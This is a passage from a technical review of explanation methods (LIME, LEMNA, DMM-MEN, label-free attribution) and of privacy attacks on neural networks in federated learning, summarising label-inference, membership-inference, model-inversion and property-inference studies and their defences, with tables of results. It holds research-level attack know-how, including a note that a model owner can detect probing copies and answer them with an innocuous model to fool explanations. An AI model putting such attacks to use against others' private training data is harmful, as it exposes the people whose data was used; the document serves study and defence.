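Every method that relies on altered copies also has a problem when almost all copies keep the original label, because the regression then has almost no variation in the labels to fit. Warnecke and colleagues found that at least 5% of the copies should change class, and that about a third of all inputs did not meet this condition. (Their text gives 29%, but the four figures in their table average 33%.) In Drebin+, 97% of malicious apps had enough copies of the other class, but only a quarter to a third of harmless ones did. Removing a suspicious feature can make a malicious app look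 harmless, but removing an ordinary feature rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. An attacker or auditor looking for the features of each class may therefore find them for "malicious" but not for "harmless".

A model's owner could also manipulate the explanation. The altered copies of an input look different from real inputs, so the owner can detect them and answer them with a second, innocuous model. Researchers have demonstrated this against LIME and SHAP, and Warnecke and colleagues expect it to work against LEMNA.

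They recommend integrated gradients or LRP when the weights are available. Otherwise they recommend LIME or a copy trained on the network's answers, but not LEMNA. An observer who holds only the front layers cannot run integrated gradients or LRP on the hidden classifier, because both start from the class score.

Researchers have continued to look for better ways to represent dependent features. In *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) point out that features of network traffic can belong to several overlapping groups, some more important than others, which a constraint on neighbours in a list cannot represent. Their framework, EXP-SEC, beat xNIDS, which they call the best existing framework, on measures that take the groups into account. The two performed about equally well on ordinary measures of accuracy,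 sparsity and stability. Grouping may therefore make explanations more useful to an analyst without making them more accurate feature by feature.

### Images and the elastic-net variant

Wang and colleagues suggested LEMNA for deep neural networks in general, but it is an odd choice for convolutional ones because the fused lasso treats the features as a one-dimensional list, while images have two dimensions. If the 28 rows of an MNIST image are placed end to end, the constraint links the last pixel of each row to the first pixel of the next, on the opposite side of the image. It doesn't directly link a pixel to the one below it, which is 28 places later in the list. With superpixels, the order depends on how the software happens to number them.

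A large S avoids these false neighbours, but it also removes the distinctive part of LEMNA. Guo and colleagues chose recurrent and fully connected networks because they considered convolutional ones uncommon in security. They say only that LEMNA could help with images. The README assigns the fused lasso to recurrent networks with sequences, and a different penalty, the elastic net, to convolutional networks with images.

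That variant comes from a separate paper with the same lead author, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*. The elastic net adds a penalty of the form

λ₁·Σ_j |β_j| + λ₂·Σ_j β_j².

The first term is the lasso penalty. The second is the ridge penalty, which tends to spread weight over correlated features, so these enter or leave the model together. The penalty doesn't depend on the order of the features, so two correlated pixels can share weight wherever they are in the image.

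The full method is called DMM-MEN, short for Dirichlet process mixture model with multiple elastic nets. Like LEMNA, it combines linear regressions with normally distributed errors. Instead of a fixed number of components, it has an upper limit J, and a "stick-breaking" rule sets their shares. The first component takes a random fraction u₁ of a stick of length 1, the second takes a fraction u₂ of what is left, and so on:

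π_j = u_j·(1 − u₁)·(1 − u₂)·…·(1 − u_(j−1)).

The last component gets the remainder. If the data need only a few components, the others can keep very small shares. Each component can also have its own balance of λ₁ and λ₂. DMM-MEN estimates all these parameters by repeatedly drawing plausible values at random, which takes longer than EM. It converts the probabilities to log-odds before fitting. Since the shares still don't depend on the input, the average prediction is again linear on the log-odds scale.

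Guo and colleagues compared the method with LIME and SHAP on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ImageNet. They kept only the 20 most important segments of each image (10 for ImageNet) and recorded how often the classifier still chose the correct class.

| Images | DMM-MEN | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99.95% | 94.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 98.32% | 90.10% |
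| ImageNet | 85.6% | 66.05% | 14.20% |

On MNIST, LIME leaves almost no room for improvement. DMM-MEN has a large lead on ImageNet, but the paper's 95% intervals for the average probability of the correct class overlap widely (48–90% for DMM-MEN and 31–69% for LIME). Explaining one image took 37.5 seconds on MNIST and 139 seconds on ImageNet.

One ImageNet photograph contained a lion and a tiger cat, and the explanation for "lion" included the cat's whiskers. When Guo and colleagues removed the whiskers, the probability of "lion" fell from 78.5% to 20.3%, so the network depended on them. Someone collecting "lion" features from such explanations would have found a feature that the classifier uses but that doesn't belong to lions.

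DMM-MEN can also summarise a whole model, one class at a time, so it is closer than LIME or LEMNA to the idea of key features of each class. It fits the mixture to many images of the class and the classifier's probabilities for them, instead of to altered copies of one image. Images that follow the same pattern share a component, and the largest coefficients mark the important pixels. In the README's example, the method found several groups of important pixels for trousers in Fashion-MNIST. The tests use the component with the most images.

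To check the summaries, Guo and colleagues changed between 50 and 150 of the highest-ranked pixels in random samples of images. When they removed the top 50 or 75 from images of the class, the classifier recognised far fewer of them, while changing the same number of random pixels had no significant effect. They also built artificial images in which the important pixels had values typical of the class and the others were random. When only 50 of the 784 pixels were set this way, the classifier assigned about half of the images to the intended class, though many looked like noise to a person.

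This kind of summary suits digits and clothing that always appear in the same position. In ordinary photographs, a cat's ear can be anywhere, so a list of fixed pixels would miss it. Guo and colleagues could not produce whole-model summaries for ImageNet, because the images have too many dimensions for the available data and the calculation would require too much computation. Even for MNIST, it took 105 minutes.

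The regression also uses only images of the class in question. If a pixel has the same brightness in all of them, the regression cannot estimate its effect on the prediction, even if the pixel is important for distinguishing that class from others.

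## Getting class features when the last layers are hidden

An observer who has only φ can tell which parts of an input the classifier ignores, but not which class each of the other parts supports. To get class features, the observer has to obtain a class score from another source, explain it with LIME or a similar method, and combine the explanations of many inputs. Researchers have tested these steps separately, but apparently no one has tested the whole procedure with an observer who sees only early layers.

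### What φ settles and what it leaves open

If two inputs have the same activations, φ(x) = φ(x′), then h(φ(x)) = h(φ(x′)) for any head h. Suppose φ is a single unit that outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂). The inputs (1, 3) and (2, 5) both give 0, so the classifier must produce the same output for both, and the observer knows this without seeing the head.

A patch of an image is likewise irrelevant to every class if covering it never changes the activations, but covering patches one at a time is not enough to show this. Suppose a pooling unit outputs the larger of its two inputs, and both are 3. It still outputs 3 if one input becomes 0, but outputs 0 if both do.

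Nearly equal activations don't give this guarantee, because a head with large weights can turn a small difference in activations into a large difference in output. In vertical federated learning, the guarantee also holds only while the other parties' data stay the same.

Suppose φ outputs one activation for whiskers and one for a snout, and the head is linear, with weights (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 2) for "dog". If both activations are 1, the explanation of the cat score is (2, 0). Swapping the two rows of the head changes this explanation to (0, 2), so the snout becomes the cat feature even though φ hasn't changed.

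Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for the party on the other side of the cut, which receives the product Wx and wants to know x. If U is any matrix with UᵀU = I, the input Ux and the weights WUᵀ give the same product throughout training, so many different inputs fit everything this party sees. Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If every entry of x must be 0 or 1, most of the alternatives are impossible, and sometimes only one candidate remains. Labelled examples can do the same for an observer of φ. Even a few rule out the swapped head, because it would classify every cat as a dog.

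### Where a class score can come from

LIME needs a number for each altered copy of the input. There are several ways to supply one:

| Source | Score to explain | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Real classifier | f_c(x) | Answers to queries |
| Substitute head h′ | h′_c(φ(x)) | φ and labelled examples |
| Similarity to examples | φ(x)·(m_c − m_r) | φ and labelled examples |
| Activations alone | φ(x₀)·φ(x), where x₀ is the original input | φ |

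If the owner returns answers, the most direct method is to query the real classifier. LIME runs as usual, and its surrogate describes the hidden head's own behaviour. φ isn't necessary, but it can reduce the number of queries, because perturbed copies with identical activations must get identical answers. φ also makes the classifier easier to copy, because the observer only has to train a new head on pairs of activations and answers. The observer can then use methods that need the network's weights.

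Without the network's answers, the observer can train a substitute head h′ on auxiliary data. The observer computes φ(x) for every labelled example, trains h′ to predict the labels from these activations, and checks its accuracy on held-out examples. LIME then explains h′_c(φ(x)), showing which parts of the input make the substitute head choose class c. The front layers should stay fixed while h′ trains, since otherwise the explanation partly describes new front layers.

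Even an accurate substitute head can fail to reproduce the hidden head's mistakes. If the hidden head learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them, but the auxiliary photographs show wolves on grass, the substitute will learn something else, and an auditor will not find the shortcut.

The similarity score needs no training. Let m_c be the average of φ over the labelled examples of class c, and m_r the average over examples of the other classes. If the averages for fur and whiskers are (3, 1) for cats and (3, 0) for dogs, the difference m_c − m_r is (0, 1), so only whiskers remain. The score amounts to a linear head with weights set by averages, and it has similar weaknesses to a trained one. If every labelled cat is sitting on a sofa, the sofa becomes a cat feature. If a class contains two very different kinds of object, m_c lies between them and may resemble neither.

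*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) tested explanations of a score that compares an input's activations with those of a chosen set of examples. It added or deleted the highest-ranked features and measured the change in the probability of the examples' majority class. The paper's method, COCOA, did best with nearly every combination of explanation method, network and dataset, although it was not specifically designed for this test.

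### Explaining activations without labels

Hidden units have no names, so it is not obvious which of them to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, avoid the choice by weighting each unit by its own activation on the original input x₀. The score for an altered copy x is then

g(x) = Σ_j φ_j(x₀)·φ_j(x) = φ(x₀)·φ(x).

Inactive units contribute nothing, and strongly active ones count most. LIME can fit its surrogate to g as it would to a class score. Suppose a method's attributions are linear in the function it explains and add up to that function's output. Then its label-free attributions add up to the squared length of φ(x₀), with both sums holding apart from a baseline. LEMNA can also be run on g, but this guarantee does not cover it, because how it assigns copies to components makes its attributions non-linear.

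The result can differ from a class explanation. Suppose fur raises one unit to 3 and whiskers raise another to 1, and let z_f and z_w show which parts are on. Then g = 9z_f + z_w, so fur gets nine times the attribution of whiskers. But if the head's weights for "cat" are (0, 2), the cat score is 2z_w and fur contributes nothing to it.

The attributions also depend on the scale of the units. Dividing the fur unit's output by ten and multiplying the head's weights on that unit by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but cuts the label-free attribution of fur from 9 to 0.09.

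Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three encoders, networks that turn an input into activations as φ does. They had trained these without labels on handwritten digits, heart recordings and small photographs. Covering the highest-ranked pixels or time steps changed the activations much more than covering random ones. The method therefore finds what an encoder responds to, but the test doesn't show whether it finds the features of each class.

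A further experiment suggests that class labels have little effect on these explanations. It compared the second-to-last layer of a digit classifier with three encoders trained without labels to reconstruct images, remove noise or fill in gaps. The classifier's importance maps had a correlation of 0.32–0.44 with the encoders' maps, and the encoders' maps had a correlation of 0.31–0.39 with each other. Training with labels therefore changed the maps no more than switching between the unlabelled tasks did.

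Crabbé and van der Schaar got a different result when they compared which training images each encoder placed closest to a given image. The correlations were 0.06–0.07 between the classifier and the other encoders, and 0.10–0.12 among the others. Class membership may therefore affect which images an encoder groups together more than which pixels it responds to. The gap between the two sets of correlations is about as large as the variation between runs or somewhat larger, and it suggests that similarity scores are better than label-free maps for finding class features. COCOA also generally beat a contrastive version of the label-free method in its own tests.

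Explaining one unit at a time is not a reliable alternative, even in networks designed to give each unit a separate meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 such networks for each of two image collections and examined the one whose units had the least similar importance maps. One unit's map highlighted the inside of a square in one image but only the edges in a similar image. The maps of several units often highlighted the same area.

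### How well substitute heads predict hidden labels

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, used a substitute head to infer labels that another party had kept private. In their "model completion" attack, a passive party adds randomly initialised layers to its bottom model after training ends, then trains the result on a few labelled records. The party also uses unlabelled records through a semi-supervised method, which uses the network's own predictions as some of the training labels.

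For three image collections, each of the two parties had half of every picture. The table compares the attack with the complete federated model, which sees both parties' data:

| Data | Classes | Labelled records | Complete model, new records | Attack, training records | Attack, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40 | 82.8% | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, correct label in top five | 100 | 400 | 75.1% | 62.7% | 43.2% |
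| CINIC-10 | 10 | 40 | 73.7% | 72.1% | 54.4% |
| Yahoo Answers, text | 10 | 100 | 71.7% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| Criteo, clicks on advertisements | 2 | 100 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Breast tissue images, F1 score | 2 | 70 | 0.834 | 0.761 | 0.752 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of real positives found. On the CIFAR and CINIC images, the attack did much better on the records used to train the federated model than on new ones. The bottom model had apparently retained information about the labels of those records.

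To find out how much the trained bottom model contributed, Fu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with the same network but random starting weights:

| Labelled records | Trained bottom model, new records | Random start, new records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 55.4% | 11.7% |
| 40 | 63.0% | 16.8% |
| 120 | 63.1% | 18.5% |
| 320 | 63.9% | 32.2% |

The trained bottom model clearly made the difference, reaching 52% with one labelled picture per class, while the random start barely beat guessing. According to *LEA*, the success of model completion depends largely on having enough auxiliary data. On CIFAR-10, about four examples per class seems to be enough, because increasing the total from 40 to 320 added less than one percentage point on new records.

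The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from the private labels. Any network trained on similar photographs might provide useful features, so a public image network would have been a better baseline than random weights. Fu and colleagues also left out data augmentation (the use of flipped or cropped copies of pictures), and this may have made the random start look weaker, since augmentation is normally part of their semi-supervised method for images.

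The passive party also needs informative features. On the Criteo data, an attacker with 12.5% of the features could hardly infer any labels. When ten parties shared the breast tissue data equally, the F1 score fell to 0.645, even with an active version of the attack. In this version, the attacker enlarges its own training steps so that the federated model relies more on the attacker's bottom model. Adding two features that another party also held raised the score to 0.764. With two parties, the active version raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures only from 63.0% to 63.4%, but on CINIC-10 it raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

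These attackers had far more than a few early layers. They had an entire ResNet-18, a standard image network, in all the image experiments and an entire BERT language model in the text experiment. The hidden part had four fully connected layers. Training adjusted the bottom model along with the new head, which is fine for inferring labels but would complicate an explanation of the original φ.

### What happens when fewer layers are visible

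*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* tested the same network with the cut at several layers, from the second-to-last to the fifth-to-last. The single passive party had all the input features. The table also includes a clustering attack, which groups similar activations instead of training a head.

| Data | Complete model | Model completion, cut at second-to-last | Model completion, cut at fifth-to-last | Clustering, cut at second-to-last | Clustering, cut at fifth-to-last |
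|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.5% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 43.2% | 29.2% | 37.9% | 18.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 75.4% | 52.8% | 26.5% | 44.3% | 13.8% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 88.8% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 20.5% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 72.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 36.3% |

Moving the cut forward by three layers brought clustering on CINIC-10 close to the 10% expected from random guessing, but model completion stayed well above chance on all five datasets. The claim in the paper's summary that the move reduces the attacks to random guessing is therefore too strong. A substitute head can evidently use information that doesn't form clear clusters. With the later cut, it even scored higher than the complete model on the traffic signs, which suggests that the two figures come from different sets of records.

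All these cuts are within five layers of the output, so the results are little evidence about an observer with only the first two or three layers of a deep network. Ye and colleagues make φ just a slice of the first layer, which they say leaves the least room for label inference. A flexible substitute head trained on φ(x) then gets only information that is already in the party's raw data.

*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks* also argues that these attacks succeed mainly because the classes match natural groups in the data. To test this, it trained the models on coarser tasks, such as telling odd digits from even ones. The paper adjusts scores on the new tasks for chance, dividing by 50% (guessing between two classes) and multiplying by 10% (guessing among ten), so a perfect attack would score only 20%. The reported score for model completion on MNIST drops from 93.9% to 18.7%. If the table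 follows the stated rule, 18.7% means that the attack got about 93% of the digits right, almost the same as before.

For CIFAR-10, merging the ten classes into five pairs lowered the score from 29.6% to 23.5%, but the lower score corresponds to a raw accuracy of 47%. The original attack closed 22% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, and the attack on the merged classes closed 34%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that substitute heads fail when classes are less natural.

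The paper's proof that deeper layers contain more information about the labels is not decisive either. It assumes that once a layer's output is known, the input adds no information about the label. For layers without randomness, this assumption implies that every layer within one party's model contains the same amount of information about the label. The attack results fit a simpler explanation, that later layers make the information easier to use.

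Defending against model completion is difficult because the attack uses what the bottom model has to learn for the task. Fu and colleagues tried adding noise to the gradients, sending fewer of them, combining both measures, and rounding them to a limited set of values. When the defences reduced the active attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25%, the federated model's own accuracy fell from 81% to about 40% with the combined defence and about 60% with rounding. *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) directly targets the correlation between activations and private labels. Unlike the combined defence and rounding, moving the cut towards the input hardly changed the complete model's accuracy in the experiments above.

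### Whether the explanations carry over

A substitute head that predicts the right labels may still rely on different features from the hidden head. Warnecke and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They trained copies of two malware detectors on the original networks' outputs. The originals had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the copies had one, two or three. The team then explained the originals and the copies with LRP and compared the ten highest-ranked features for each input.

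A copy and the original shared about 70% of their top ten features on the Android detector, Drebin+, and about 55% on the PDF detector, Mimicus+. Both figures are far above chance, since two random lists of ten from the 135 PDF features would share about 7%. An analyst who relied on a copy would still get three to five of the top ten features wrong.

Unlike these copies, a substitute head on visible front layers shares φ with the original, which should make the explanations more similar. But it also learns from labels instead of the original's outputs, which should make them less similar. No published figure seems to cover this case. LIME would add random variation, so anyone using it to compare two heads should use the same altered copies of the input for both.

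Explanations can differ even when predictions agree perfectly. Suppose one activation responds to whiskers and another to pointed ears, and the two are always equal in the auxiliary data because every picture shows either both parts or neither. Three linear heads then predict alike:

| Head weights | Score with both parts | Score with whiskers only | Score with ears only | Attributions (whiskers, ears) |
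|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 | (0, 3) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) |

Measuring accuracy on the original pictures cannot distinguish these three heads, because they differ only on altered copies with one part missing, which are the inputs LIME uses. Running the real classifier on one such copy would show which head is right. If the two units were duplicates, their activations would stay equal even on altered copies. The explanations in terms of whiskers and ears would then agree, and only the credit given to each unit would differ.

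The training method affects which weights a head learns. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the activation, so equal activations give equal gradients, and plain gradient descent never changes the difference between the two weights. A substitute head that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5). A hidden head that starts at (0.9, −0.9) keeps its difference of 1.8 and ends at (2.4, 0.6). A ridge penalty also favours the even split, whose squared weights add up to 4.5, compared with 9 when one weight is 3 and the other is 0.

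Training several substitute heads and keeping the features they agree on is a sensible precaution, but it can give false confidence because heads trained the same way may all split the weight evenly while the hidden head doesn't. The Drebin+ copies shared about 85% of their top features with each other, but 70% with the original.

### From single explanations to class features

Once the observer has explanations for many inputs, the simplest summary is an average. Let A_cj be the average attribution of feature j in explanations of class c. Subtracting the average of the other classes gives

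D_cj = A_cj − average of A_kj over all other classes k.

With two classes, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Average for cat | Average for dog | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Snout | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Fur has the largest attribution for cats but cancels out, leaving whiskers as the cat feature. This result depends on the list of classes. Adding lorries, with zeros for all three features, changes the cat values to 0.25 for fur, 0.375 for whiskers and −0.2 for the snout. Fur is now a cat feature too, because it helps distinguish cats from lorries.

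The subtraction can go wrong when each class's explanations refer to a different score. In Warnecke and colleagues' PDF data, the top features for malicious files included JavaScript, which occurred in 88% of malicious files and 6% of harmless ones, and the average page position, which was present in every file. Suppose a feature present in every file adds 0.3 to the score for "malicious" and takes 0.3 from the score for "harmless". Subtracting the averages, 0.3 and −0.3, gives 0.6, although the feature cannot distinguish any two files. Explaining the "malicious" score for both kinds of file avoids this, because both averages are then 0.3 and the difference is 0.

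Averaging reduces the random variation between LIME runs, but not errors that all the explanations share, such as those caused by a substitute head that relies on the wrong feature. With many features, some will also differ between classes by chance. Checking the ranking on inputs left out of the averaging would expose many of these chance differences.

Averaging attributions over a class works less well when the inputs in the class vary. If half of all malicious apps get an attribution of 0.8 for sending text messages and the other half get 0.8 for code that takes over the phone, each feature averages 0.4, which doesn't match any of the apps. A feature that counts for the class in some inputs and against it in others can average to zero and be missed.

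Grouping the explanations first can prevent this. The observer treats each explanation as a list of attributions, scales the lists to a common length, groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm and averages within each group. Warnecke and colleagues' results for Android bytecode show why this could work. In three malware families, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted identical instruction sequences in all members of a family. In the GoldDream family, the sequence came from code that intercepts text messages and phone calls. But the researchers knew the families in advance, and both methods give the same result every time. LIME and LEMNA results vary between runs, so the observer should average several runs for each input before grouping, or the groups may reflect random variation.

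Images need one more step because the same feature can appear in different places. If a cat's ear is equally likely to be in any of ten positions, averaging pixel by pixel gives each position only a tenth of the ear's attribution. The observer would have to compare the highlighted patches wherever they occur. To do this, the observer could use the front layers, φ, to turn each patch into activations, then average each feature map over all positions to remove most of the information about location. Patches with similar averages would count as the same feature. However, early layers respond mainly to colours and textures, so this method would probably group cat fur with dog fur.

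## Use in attacks on privacy and integrity

An attacker who knows that whiskers mark the class "cat" still cannot tell whether anyone trained on cats in a given round. Wang and colleagues wanted to find this out, partly because a label that very few clients hold can reveal which of them took part. Their proposal lacks a step for recognising and counting labels in the update of the front layers.

### Counting labels in a front-layer update

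In the simplest model, every client that trains on class c changes the weights by the same amount r_c, the reference update for that class, and the changes add up. If n_c clients train on class c, the combined update is

u = Σ_c n_c·r_c.

The server sends out an average, so the attacker first multiplies the change in the global model by the number of clients.

Suppose three numbers record the changes in the weights of a fur unit, a whisker unit and a snout unit. The reference update is (1, 1, 0) for cats and (1, 0, 1) for dogs, and the clients' combined update is (10, 6, 4). Only training on cats changes the whisker unit and only training on dogs changes the snout unit, so six clients trained on cats and four on dogs. The fur unit's change of 10 matches the sum of these counts. The clients can be counted even though both classes share fur, because each class also has a feature of its own.

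Now add foxes, with a reference update of (2, 1, 1). Five combinations produce the same update:

| Cat | Dog | Fox | Total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

An attacker who knew the total could pick the right row. But in Wang and colleagues' setting, the attacker only estimates the total from the number of selected clients and the average number of labels per client, so neighbouring rows would be easy to confuse.

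The update alone determines the counts only if no reference update is a weighted sum of the others. Front layers usually have enough weights for this. The first layer of Wang and colleagues' convolutional network has 250, not counting biases, for ten classes. Classes with nearly identical reference updates are a bigger problem. If the reference update is (1, 0.1, 0) for cats and (1, 0, 0.1) for dogs, six cats and four dogs add up to (10, 0.6, 0.4), while seven cats and three dogs add up to (10, 0.7, 0.3). Errors of 0.1, or 1% of the largest entry, can therefore change each count by one.

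Such errors are likely because one client's cats may be indoors and another's outdoors. If each entry of each client's update varies independently by about 0.1, the estimated number of cat clients in this example is typically off by about two.

Training isn't additive either. Suppose each step moves a weight halfway from its current value towards 1. Starting from 0, one step changes it by 0.5, but two steps change it by only 0.75 in total. The clients in Wang and colleagues' work made three passes over their data before sending an update, so a client with twice as many cat pictures would not produce twice the update. A client that trains on cats and dogs together may also produce an update that differs from the sum of the updates it would get from training on each separately.

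Contributions can also cancel. In the earlier example of the fur unit, the error was −0.9 for a cat or a dog and +2.1 for a lorry. With everything else equal, seven pictures of cats and three of lorries would leave the unit's weights unchanged. An attacker could then wrongly conclude that the training data contained no furry animals.

The 2019 counting formula for the output layer is a special case of the same model. It uses one weight at a time, with a reference update of w_p for the class in question and w_n for every other class. The classes are much easier to tell apart in the output layer than in the front layers because w_p and w_n have opposite signs and each class has its own weights.

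### What explanations would add

An attacker with labelled examples and a complete model can measure the reference updates directly. As in the 2019 attack, it calibrates on one class at a time, but it records the changes in the front layers. It can then drop the weights that change in the same way for every class and fit the counts to the rest. LIME or LEMNA would list image patches or bytes rather than weights. Using either method also requires labelled examples, so it doesn't reduce the data the attacker needs.

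Explanations don't solve one problem for an attacker who lacks the head h. Training φ requires an error signal from h, so the reference updates depend on the hidden weights. In the fur example, the hidden head's weights from the fur unit to cat, dog and lorry were 2, 2 and −1. Suppose a substitute head has weights 2, 0 and −1 and gives the same probabilities. It produces an error of −1.9 for a cat and +0.1 for a dog, while the real head produces −0.9 for both. The attacker would expect this unit to separate cats from dogs, but it does not do so in the real updates.

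A participant in the partly encrypted system of Mazzone and colleagues might avoid this problem. The participants train through the encrypted output layer and jointly decrypt the error signal when it reaches the readable layers. By training on one class at a time, a participant could apparently obtain reference updates from the real head without seeing it. The front-layer attack is most plausible in this setting, where it doesn't require an explanation method.

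Explanations could still help an attacker check the reference updates. If every cat in the attacker's auxiliary data is lying on a sofa, the reference update for "cat" partly reflects the sofas, and LIME might expose the mistake. Finding out whether such checks matter would require comparing label counts made with and without the explanations. Wang and colleagues tested neither version on the front layers, and no later test seems to have appeared.

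### How leakage varies by layer

Mazzone and colleagues measured other kinds of leakage from the front layers by testing how three types of privacy attack depend on which layers the attacker can see. They deliberately trained vulnerable networks on small amounts of data, so their results are more useful for comparing layers than for estimating the risk in a typical system.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. Mazzone and colleagues used an attack by Nasr and colleagues that trains a classifier on records whose membership the attacker already knows. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would score 50%. On Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records, the attack scored 90.1% with the activations of the output layer but only 55.1% with those of the layer before it. On MNIST, the corresponding scores were 64.5% and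 50.8%. Adding the activations of earlier layers to those of a later one gave the attacker no significant advantage.

The activations of the front layers therefore reveal little about individual records. Gradients made the attack more accurate, but an observer can't calculate them without the later layers or help from someone who has them.

Model inversion tries to reconstruct training examples or a typical example of a class. The methods that Mazzone and colleagues considered adjust an artificial input x step by step and need the derivative

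∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x,

where a₁ is the output of the first layer. The second factor requires the first layer's weights. They conclude that hiding this layer blocks these particular attacks, although they did not test this and leave open whether other attacks could get round it. Hiding only the output layer is weaker protection, because a participant who can run chosen inputs through the encrypted training may still obtain the first factor. Mazzone and colleagues reconstructed a recognisable face from a fully visible network after only a few passes through the training data. When all the images in a class are similar, as with photographs of one person, such a picture may reveal more about the class than a LIME explanation would.

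The third type, property inference, is the closest to recognising labels in an update. The attacker looks for a characteristic of the training data unrelated to the network's task. Mazzone and colleagues trained a network to classify faces by gender and tried to detect whether a batch of 32 images showed people whom the dataset labels as black. They computed gradients for batches with and without the property and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the two kinds of batch apart. The table gives its accuracy for each layer in four training runs. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

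| Run | Convolution 1 | Convolution 2 | Convolution 3 | Fully connected 1 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 81.4% | 88.1% | 95.1% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 60.3% | 74.3% | 72.0% | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 69.6% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 86.7% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 99.9% | 96.0% |

Mazzone and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the layers, but the first convolutional layer scored at least 60% in every run and leaked more than the output layer in two of the four. Front-layer gradients can therefore contain a recognisable trace of what was in a batch. This is encouraging for the 2019 proposal, since a class label should leave at least as strong a trace as a property irrelevant to the task.

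The attack worked on the gradient of a single batch, but a federated update combines many batches from many clients, which may make the attack less effective. It failed on a second task, distinguishing capital from small letters in a handwriting network, whichever layers the attacker used. Where it succeeded, the random forest learned the trace from labelled gradients, without using any explanation of the network.

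As a defence, Mazzone and colleagues encrypt the layers that leak most. In a test with three participants, two of them controlled by the attacker, encrypting the output layer reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 73.2% to 54.2%. Training a small network on 90 images took 727 hours this way, compared with 2,233 hours with every layer encrypted and about a minute with none. The software is a prototype, but it is still far too slow for most uses. Encrypting only the output layer also leaves the convolutional layers in the table exposed. Mazzone and colleagues suggest protecting the readable layers with differential privacy, which formally limits leakage but can reduce accuracy.

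### LIME applied to a network's weights

Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) came closer to the missing step in *Lessons Learned*. They used LIME to explain how an attacker's classifier infers a property of the training data from a network's weights, rather than how the network classifies an image.

The target was a small MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 101,770 weights and biases, about 99% of them in the first layer. The attacker wanted to know whether the network's training images contained added noise. Stock and colleagues trained 2,000 shadow models, networks of the same design, on each version of the data, with and without noise. They then trained a classifier to identify the version from a network's weights, and it was right every time on new networks. Separately trained networks can have the same units in a different order, so the classifier treats the units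 of each layer as an unordered set. A participant in federated learning doesn't have this problem, because its copy starts from the same global model as everyone else's.

Stock and colleagues then used LIME to explain the decisions of two attack classifiers that they had trained in the same way on the same shadow models. They gave LIME the target's weights as if they were the pixels of an image, with each weight as a separate part. The two explanations clearly differed, especially in which weights were most and least important. Stock and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely on different parts of the network.

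LIME's results are weak evidence for this. Stock and colleagues compared two classifiers on a single network and plotted only the first 784 values, less than 1% of the total. An ordinary least-squares fit would need more than 101,770 altered copies to determine every attribution, while LIME's default for images is 1,000. They used the same random seed for both classifiers. This removes one source of variation, but small differences in the classifiers' outputs could still produce very different rankings. Explaining one classifier with two different seeds would have shown how much of the difference comes from LIME.

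Stock and colleagues' experiments with a defence support the conclusion better. "Property unlearning" adjusts a trained network until a given attack classifier can no longer infer which property its training data had. It worked against that classifier and reduced the networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but a different attack classifier could usually still infer the property. Even after they repeated the procedure against 15 classifiers, some new classifiers correctly identified the property for most or all of the 200 networks. Others were now consistently wrong, which also reveals the property to anyone who knows to reverse their answers.

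If a label affects many weights in the same way, an attacker could find it through several different sets of weights, and protecting only one set would achieve little. A short list of "cat units" would therefore be the wrong thing to look for.

Changing the training data worked better. Adding random noise to the images reduced the attack's accuracy on MNIST from 100% to 51% and the network's own accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. On a collection of faces, adding sparse black and white pixels reduced the attack's accuracy from 86.5% to 53% and the network's by 4.4 points. For census records, training on artificial data worked best, but the attack was still 61.5% accurate. Stock and colleagues did not let the attacker retrain on data with the same changes, and they expect that such retraining would weaken the defence.

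### Explanations that leak private data

Explanations can also leak information. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, infer membership or reconstruct private data. They argue that the usual labels "black-box" and "white-box" mix up what the attacker knows about the model with how the attacker gets the explanation. A service can keep its weights secret and still return exact gradients, which may be almost as useful to an attacker as the weights.

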